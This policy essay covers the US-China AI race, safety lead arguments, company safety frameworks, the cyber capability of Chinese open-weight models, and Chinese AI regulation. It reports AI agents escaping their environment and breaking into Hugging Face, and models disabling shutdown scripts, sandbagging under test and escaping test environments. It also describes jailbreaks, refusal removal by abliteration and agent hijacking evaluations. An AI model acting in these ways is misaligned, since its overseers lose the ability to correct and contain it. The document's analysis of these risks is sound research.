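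If a third team is added to Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead over a Chinese rival doesn't always let the leader choose a higher safety level. Suppose the leader has an American rival 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.4, and a Chinese rival 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8. It can choose a safety level of up to 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 without provoking the American rival and up to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 without provoking the Chinese one, so it has to keep to 0.125. If export controls doubled its lead over the Chinese rival, that limit would stay the same. At the original lead, the Chinese rival would set the limit only if the enmity between the American companies fell below 0.2.

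Staff at the US companies describe their situation in similar terms. In a letter covered by Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who also signed the letter, agreeing with a commenter that many supporters expect drastic change and want it to come slightly later, once people better understand how to control these systems.

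In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei called legislation "the only solution" to the pressure of the commercial race. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas nothing similar binds the United States and China. He also told ChinaTalk that opponents of such laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, which is why he wanted export controls first. His plan therefore needs both a lead over China and a law at home. Without the law, a longer lead mostly gives American companies more time to race one another. In a footnote to his April 2025 essay, he said he doubted that companies in democracies would slow down at all, and compared the attempt to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe".

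Having several American companies also has an advantage, because if one pauses, the others continue and the national lead stays about the same. The company that pauses may still lose its own position. The fear of losing to China is therefore a weaker reason for one company not to pause than the fear of losing to another American company. If the US had only a single project, as in *AI 2027*, a pause would shrink the national lead.

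### When AI does the research

AI systems that speed up AI research could make a six-month lead much more valuable or almost worthless. At one point in *AI 2027*, AI systems speed up research 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. These numbers are fictional, but one can use them to work out what would happen to a lead.

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead when its systems start to speed up its research 25-fold. A Chinese developer needs six months at ordinary speed to reach the same point. In that time, the American developer could make twelve and a half years of ordinary progress. If it instead spent five months on safety and only the last on research, it would still be about two years of ordinary progress ahead. A lead is therefore most valuable just before the acceleration begins. Aschenbrenner similarly wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a fast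 intelligence explosion.

The effect reverses once the follower has such a system too. If its research ran at 25 times the ordinary speed, a developer six months behind would need about a week to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an automated researcher, as Aschenbrenner feared, China could start its own intelligence explosion. It could finish first if it also took fewer precautions. Whether US companies can pause without losing their lead therefore depends on their security.

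AI could also shorten the safety work, but fitting five years of research into six months would require a tenfold speedup. Anthropic's current safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a "dramatic acceleration", and a doubling would still leave two and a half years of work. People would also have to trust the systems doing the research. In the *AI 2027* plan, humans don't fully trust the AI, so they read its experiment reports and argue about them. Their reading speed limits how fast safety research can go, while nothing similar slows down a developer that only wants more capable models.

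### What companies promise about competitors

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability and during the development of a model with "Critical" capability.

In April 2025, OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions for any adjustment: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and "still keep safeguards at ...".

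The exception does not distinguish between American and Chinese developers. A Chinese company could therefore trigger it by publishing the weights of a high-risk model with safeguards that anyone could remove. If Chinese models reach each dangerous level about six months after US ones, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its safeguards about six months after introducing them.

In May 2026 OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was overhauling its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The exception for competitors predates the overhaul and may have changed with it.

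GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that promises less. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

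Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. This set includes at least its existing filters and security measures against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The second set contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

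Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone is that if a careful company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The reasoning is sound if the careful company would have made the others safer by staying in front, through its research or its example. But every company can make this argument about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

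Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow development alone, without help from regulators.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies count against the premise that the leader will use its lead for safety. Neither company promises to slow down because it is ahead, and both reserve the right to do less on safety if other developers do less.

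### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI has nevertheless slowed down for safety at least once. In August 2026, some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. eWeek adds that the pause covered OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and that the company gave no date for resuming it.

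This was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI made it with American and Chinese competitors close behind. But it acted after an accident, and the lead-for-safety argument depends on a company stopping before one. OpenAI also kept releasing models, including GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, within weeks of the break-in. The pause affected later models, so customers and competitors could hardly see it. A company can keep up such a pause only until it runs out of finished models to sell.

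Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than his company when he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". This suggests that at least some of the people in charge would use a lead to work on safety if they thought they could.

The limited release of Mythos Preview in the spring is a more ambiguous case. Legal uncertainty gave Anthropic another reason to hold the model back, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay was for safety or legal reasons.

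### What to do with a short lead

People who accept that a six-month lead is too short draw different conclusions. Amodei concluded that the lead should be widened. In a 2026 essay about 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies already have most of what they need and mainly have to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. One appeal of export controls is that they slow China without speeding up US developers.

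In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead from export controls improves safety as long as enmity stays the same. If controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.25. Nobody can measure enmity between countries, but Beijing probably sees a policy of holding back its industry as unfriendly. Controls also don't reduce competition between American companies. Amodei seems less satisfied with controls than he was, and wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws, export controls and data collection "are not enough".

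Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports a different conclusion, that the US lead is already large enough to allow for safety rules. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much total compute as China and that the gap is growing. If that is right, some extra testing would use up little of the advantage. The argument is weakened by the fact that Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute has not produced a comfortable lead in models. It is still a good reply to the claim that even modest safety rules would make the United States lose the race to China.

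Others would slow down regardless of the lead, because winning the race would still end in disaster if nobody knew how to control the resulting system. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this view some support. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.1, the leader gets 0.125 by racing. If it could credibly drop out, the follower would have no competitor and could choose complete safety, which would be worth 1 − e = 0.2 to the former leader. Dropping out is better whenever the lead, Δ, is less than e(1 − e), which is 0.16 here. With a lead of 0.2, racing is better because it gives 0.25.

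A short lead can be an argument for the leader to give up the race, but only if the follower is the only other competitor and uses the resulting freedom to be careful. The US and China each have several companies, so if one withdrew, the rest would still be racing.

The remaining option is an international agreement, which would reduce the need to stay ahead. Under Kokotajlo's preferred plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, countries would jointly limit the growth of AI, stop at systems that outperform top human experts, and wait there until alignment is solved. In 2025, Amodei doubted that the US and Chinese governments would agree to anything so ambitious without truly convincing evidence that AI was about to endanger civilisation. He told people who wanted a pause that producing this evidence should be their first task. The break-in at Hugging Face falls well short of that standard,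 but it persuaded one company to stop part of its work while its rivals carried on.

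## What US rules do not reach: Chinese open-weight models

A US safety law or a pause by US companies has a limited effect if other developers publish models of similar ability. The effect depends on US reach, which is the share of dangerous capability that US laws and US companies' safeguards can affect. For example, if only closed American models can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, US reach over it is nearly complete, because the companies can refuse the request, ban the account or obey a law that tells them to. Once a single open-weight model can carry out the same attack, an attacker can use that model instead, and stricter rules for US companies make little difference.

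US law still applies to American businesses that use Chinese models and to American companies that rent them out. It therefore has considerable reach over law-abiding companies that use these models, but very little over criminals abroad who do.

### Why safeguards don't survive a download

If Moonshot deleted Kimi K3 from Hugging Face, the copies people had already downloaded would still work. The model's licence can forbid harmful uses, but criminals will ignore it.

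A downloaded model lacks the filters and account checks that protect a closed model, because those run on the developer's servers. Its trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove them, for example by training the model a little further or by abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that accompanies a refusal. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the cost of removing the safeguards from a recent Z.ai model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

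The size of a model like Kimi K3 is a bigger obstacle to misuse, because most people would have to rent servers or go through a hosting company to run it.

Further training can also make published weights more capable after release. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is the same model as K3 with much more training. Few people who download K3 have Moonshot's compute or staff, but others can still raise its capabilities above the level measured by a safety test on the release date.

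### The Kimi K3 cyber test

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights came out. One part used ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

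K3 scored 32% on this test, compared with 76% for the best US models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while those models did so on about half the tasks.

The other part was a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". Its 32 steps include exploring the network, stealing passwords and extracting data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so K3 probably did less than half of the work on a typical attempt.

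K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, but the attacker could also make each attempt against a different company.

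The two agencies called the results preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had built in a route for the attack, and the testers gave K3 its initial access. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

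They also switched off the outer safeguards of the US models, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The scores therefore measure what the models can do, and the gap between what an ordinary attacker can get from the US models and from K3 is smaller. For some attacks, K3 may even be more useful than a stronger US model that refuses.

### GLM-5.2 and its predecessors

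GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model with the greatest cyber ability when Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI judged it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, so its lag in this field was shorter than its six-month lag overall. It remained well behind the strongest US models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
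| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without malicious framing, it never refused, over as many as 300 turns. An attacker who doesn't reveal a malicious purpose would therefore face few refusals.

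GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the US ones. CAISI checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right, so the danger is hard to judge. Some Chinese models have relevant knowledge. DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. These figures come from a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

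GLM-5.2 did best at resisting agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model, and none worked. Finding new attacks by automated search was harder for GLM-5.2 than for other open-weight models, but easier than for closed US models.

DeepSeek's models had done far worse in CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese AI, in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI has since changed its tests,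 so the figures for the two years aren't directly comparable. Still, GLM-5.2's results suggest that a Chinese developer can fix much of this weakness within a year.

Resistance to hijacking protects a business that uses the model honestly, so the business has good reason to keep it. Refusals are meant to protect other people from the user, but the user of an open-weight model can remove those refusals. Z.ai's progress therefore makes GLM safer to adopt but not much harder to misuse.

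### How long defenders have

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to find and repair the weaknesses a new closed model can attack, before an open-weight model can do the same. The institute estimated this lag at four to seven months in July 2026, shorter than the six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

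The estimate came from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than another model of about that age. UK AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

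In April, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, a US developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committee took this as evidence that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cyber security. This five-month lag is within the range that UK AISI had already measured, but the models that arrive after such a lag are now more dangerous.

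In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model, whose weights were released in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new, better-secured simulated networks. Neither could complete the hardest network. The institute said the gap had "broadly held" since the previous comparison. Results for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are less alarming. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, but still behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

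How much US companies' safeguards can still affect depends on how fast the frontier advances during the lag. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace holds, open-weight models that are L months behind can complete tasks 2^(−L/4.7) times as long as frontier models can, or 55% as long for a four-month lag and 36% for a seven-month lag. Closed models' safeguards would then matter mainly for attacks that require tasks too long for open-weight models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, which briefly gave closed models a larger advantage.

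Defenders can't use all of the lag, because someone has to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch, and customers have to install it. Defenders have more time if a company gives them a new model before everyone else, and less if a criminal gets into a closed model through a stolen or resold account.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were hacked over a few days in late September and early October. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a DeepSeek model to run a Chinese open-source security-testing tool. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November "a marked rise" since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

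According to the British agency, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. The idea of preparation time therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks, since it implies that they would have used abilities that had recently spread from closed models to open ones. DeepSeek is also not the obvious choice for someone who wants the open-weight model that is best at hacking, since V4 Pro was the weaker of the two Chinese models that UK AISI tested in July.

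V4 Pro was much cheaper, though. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full run on the simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or 71 with V4 Pro. Against thousands of badly maintained systems, 71 attempts with a model that is mediocre at hacking may well do more harm than a single attempt with a good one.

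The lag gives defenders time to prepare for new kinds of attack, but old kinds become a bigger threat as their price falls, and the months of warning for those have already passed. The evidence that open weights caused the rise is still weak. Resold access to closed models may account for part of the rise, and nobody has shown that the attacks in South Korea would have failed without DeepSeek.

### Who uses Chinese models

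Chinese models made up about 41% of downloads of open models from Hugging Face in the year to spring 2026, according to figures in Huxiu's *别再问追没追上* (2026). On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen 5.6 trillion between November 2024 and November 2025, more than Meta's Llama. These figures describe developer activity, while ChatGPT is still far ahead among consumers worldwide. Download counts also don't distinguish between someone who tries a model once and someone who builds a business on it.

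The House investigation gives details about Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Qwen models help Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

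Airbnb answered that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Both run the Chinese models in the United States, which the committees concede greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Such use is also hard to count, because downloading a free model leaves no purchase record.

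The committees compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The comparison captures how a cheap product becomes hard to remove, but it fits less well on the question of control, because Beijing can't switch off a model that runs on an American server. Beijing could stop the supply of new versions, and a company that had built its products around Qwen would then have to keep using an ageing model or pay to switch to another.

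### The case for open weights

Much of what the public knows about Chinese models comes from their open weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own machines without asking either company for permission. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

Users also have practical reasons to choose open-weight models. A hospital or bank can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to one task, and rely on it not to change when a supplier updates its service. Competition also pushes prices down. Williams warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that the US bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

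Moonshot argues that open weights help defenders because more organisations can inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). This is true of organisations with staff who can act on what a model finds, but less true of the weakly defended ones that K3 was able to attack in simulation. A model that writes patches doesn't help an organisation that never installs them, and because an attacker needs only one flaw, a defender has to find and close all the serious ones.

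American companies also publish weights. Meta has released those of its Llama models, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had over 20 times as many downloads in its first month as Kimi K2 Thinking, by CAISI's count. US rules therefore face the same problem with American models once their weights are public. The US government could forbid companies to release dangerous weights, but users would then have even more reason to choose Chinese models. The House committees instead want a national effort to build American open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but a strong American model could not be recalled after its weights were released either.

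### What Washington can still do

The US government had not restricted Chinese models or punished their developers as of mid-November, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Disclosure would discourage some businesses from using these models and give the government better figures on their use, at little cost.

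The House committees go further. Their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a ban makes sense if the worry is hidden behaviour in a model that runs a power grid. It would not have protected the banks in South Korea, because it would not have applied to their attacker.

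Rules for hosting companies could reach some attackers. The government could require American companies that rent out the largest Chinese models to filter requests and check customers, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. This would restore some of the safeguards that are lost when a model's weights are downloaded. But attackers could switch to a foreign host or a smaller model, and honest customers might do the same if the checks were inconvenient.

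Sanctions put pressure on developers rather than users. In July, the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. But Z.ai has released some of the most capable open-weight models in the world while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology but does not stop anyone from downloading its GLM models. Heavier sanctions might deter American businesses from using future models, but they could not affect copies already in circulation.

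Defenders can act faster without Chinese cooperation and without knowing who the attacker is. The CNAS report, in Huxiu's translation, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, and that the US cyber security agency, CISA, issue alerts. That would be much faster than CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which came 22 days after the weights were published, or the first joint results on Kimi K3, which came a week after its launch. Moonshot's recent delays between launching a model and publishing its weights help, because testers can warn the public and Moonshot while the weights are still private. Against this autumn's attacks, though, installing known patches would have been more useful.

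The remaining option is a standard for release that developers in both countries accept. Moonshot has set some limits of its own. It removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on the company's own cyber test from 90.5% to 81.0%, and it says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne). Moonshot followed this rule with K3.1 Pro, which still matched Mythos 5. If the frontier includes closed models, the rule lets Moonshot publish weights with any cyber capability that a US company's closed model already has.

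Under a stricter standard, developers would either not publish weights above a set level of danger or wait a minimum time after closed models first reach that level. A 12-month delay would give defenders about twice as long as they have now. One capable developer that stayed outside the agreement could undo it, and American law can't compel a company in Beijing to join, though the Chinese government could. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. If he is right, a decision in Beijing may shrink the supply of dangerous open weights regardless of US policy.

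## What Chinese developers and regulators do about safety

The Chinese government already decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use, so it could probably also stop a company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Whether it would do so depends partly on what it means by safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for three different aims. The first is to keep models from producing text and images that the Communist Party forbids. The second is to protect individuals from harms such as fraud, leaked personal data or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The third is to prevent catastrophes, which includes stopping models from helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and avoiding loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

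Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests may still explain how to grow a virus. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes some of what the Chinese state counts as AI safety as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

### Binding rules

The most important binding rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's safety and file it with the CAC. The measures require output to reflect "core socialist values", but they also forbid discrimination and protect personal data.

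A 2024 document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, describes the test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and copyright infringement. Reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer.

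A service can therefore pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000. That may be reasonable for biased or politically awkward replies, but it is far too loose for instructions on making a pathogen, where one accurate answer could be enough. Under the document, providers should also be careful with AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and watch for AI helping with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of this.

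Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) says labelling and new sector-specific rules drove stricter enforcement this year. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance products, the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

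Most of what the authorities added in 2026 protects users. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on liability for harm from deepfakes, cloned voices and false statements by chatbots (Mills 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). China also has new rules on anthropomorphic AI, chatbots that imitate a human companion. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to bring in a human when a user talked of suicide and to remind users to take a break after two hours. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, mentions AI for the first time but adds no binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a briefing from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that researches and tests AI safety.

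The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Posting model weights for download does not by itself count as such a service. A company can therefore train a dangerous model, use it internally and publish it on an American website without taking the test. Anyone who then uses the model to build a public chatbot in China has to file the chatbot with regulators, but the requirement does not cover a hacker who runs the model privately.

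Export controls may eventually close part of this gap. In their July talks on limiting foreign access to Chinese models, officials also discussed licences and considered making leaks of model technology an offence under the National Security Law (RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026)). By late October the government had introduced new AI export controls, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described as "not the end of open weight". In the summer, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether the plans were motivated by worry about uncontrolled AI or about leaks of know-how. The motive matters because controls written to protect trade secrets would still allow the export of a dangerous model that contained none.

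### Non-binding frameworks

Chinese policy on catastrophic risk consists almost entirely of advice and promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that can't fine companies for breaking them. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data, and be open about what their models can do.

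The government's main advice is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated each September since 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says version 2.0, published in September 2025, is not binding but could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. That version sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). It already covered loss of control and the abuse of open models.

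TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific. It describes models that changed or disabled a script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and acknowledges that safeguards on open models can do little. An appendix covers AI agents.

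The same document calls innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the safety risks to China's AI industry. But the officials who wrote it clearly know the research on loss of control. The CAC supervised the work, and its technical institutes helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

| Rule or promise | Date | Binding | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
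| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | yes | content, some user protection |
| AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | no | user protection, some prevention of catastrophe |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | yes | content and user protection |
| Rules on anthropomorphic AI | 2026 | yes | user protection |
| Court guidance on liability | September 2026 | through the courts | user protection |
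| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | no | all three |

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without new binding law. That may soon change, as officials announced in November safety standards that would run from development to deployment, along with planned legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable. Standards that apply to development could cover internal use, which the current rules leave out.

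### Institutes and their tests

China's closest equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in early 2025. Prominent experts created it by linking existing institutions (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). So far the association has mostly represented China abroad rather than tested models. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

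Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tests models. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which has two kinds of threshold. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and limited deployment, and crossing a red line calls for stopping development or deployment.

The laboratory applied these thresholds to Chinese and American models in seven areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research without human control. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are more than a year old, and the cyber result in particular is out of date.

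Concordia AI has since run its own monitoring platform, which scores models on their dangerous capabilities and on how well their safeguards hold. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had introduced a new version of the platform in July, so part of the rise may come from changes to the tests.

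State bodies have put less emphasis on loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against hacking. A state-led benchmark announced in July 2026 covers data leaks and false answers (Chen 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). CAICT, a government research institute, also runs safety assessments, but companies choose whether to register (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

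### Grades for the developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of companies. Seven outside experts, including the head of a Beijing safety institute, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. "Risk assessment" below covers the tests a company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities and those done by outsiders.

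| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms but worse than both on risk assessment. One would expect this if Chinese companies mostly do what Chinese law requires. The institute similarly attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment. One recommendation describes complete reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of very advanced AI.

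The grades are only the average judgement of seven reviewers. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, so the others may have done work that the reviewers never saw. Nationality explains only part of the pattern, since the American company xAI failed and the French company Mistral came last. No company got better than D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

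None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required it to publish a framework by February 2025. It had broken that commitment and was 16 months late.

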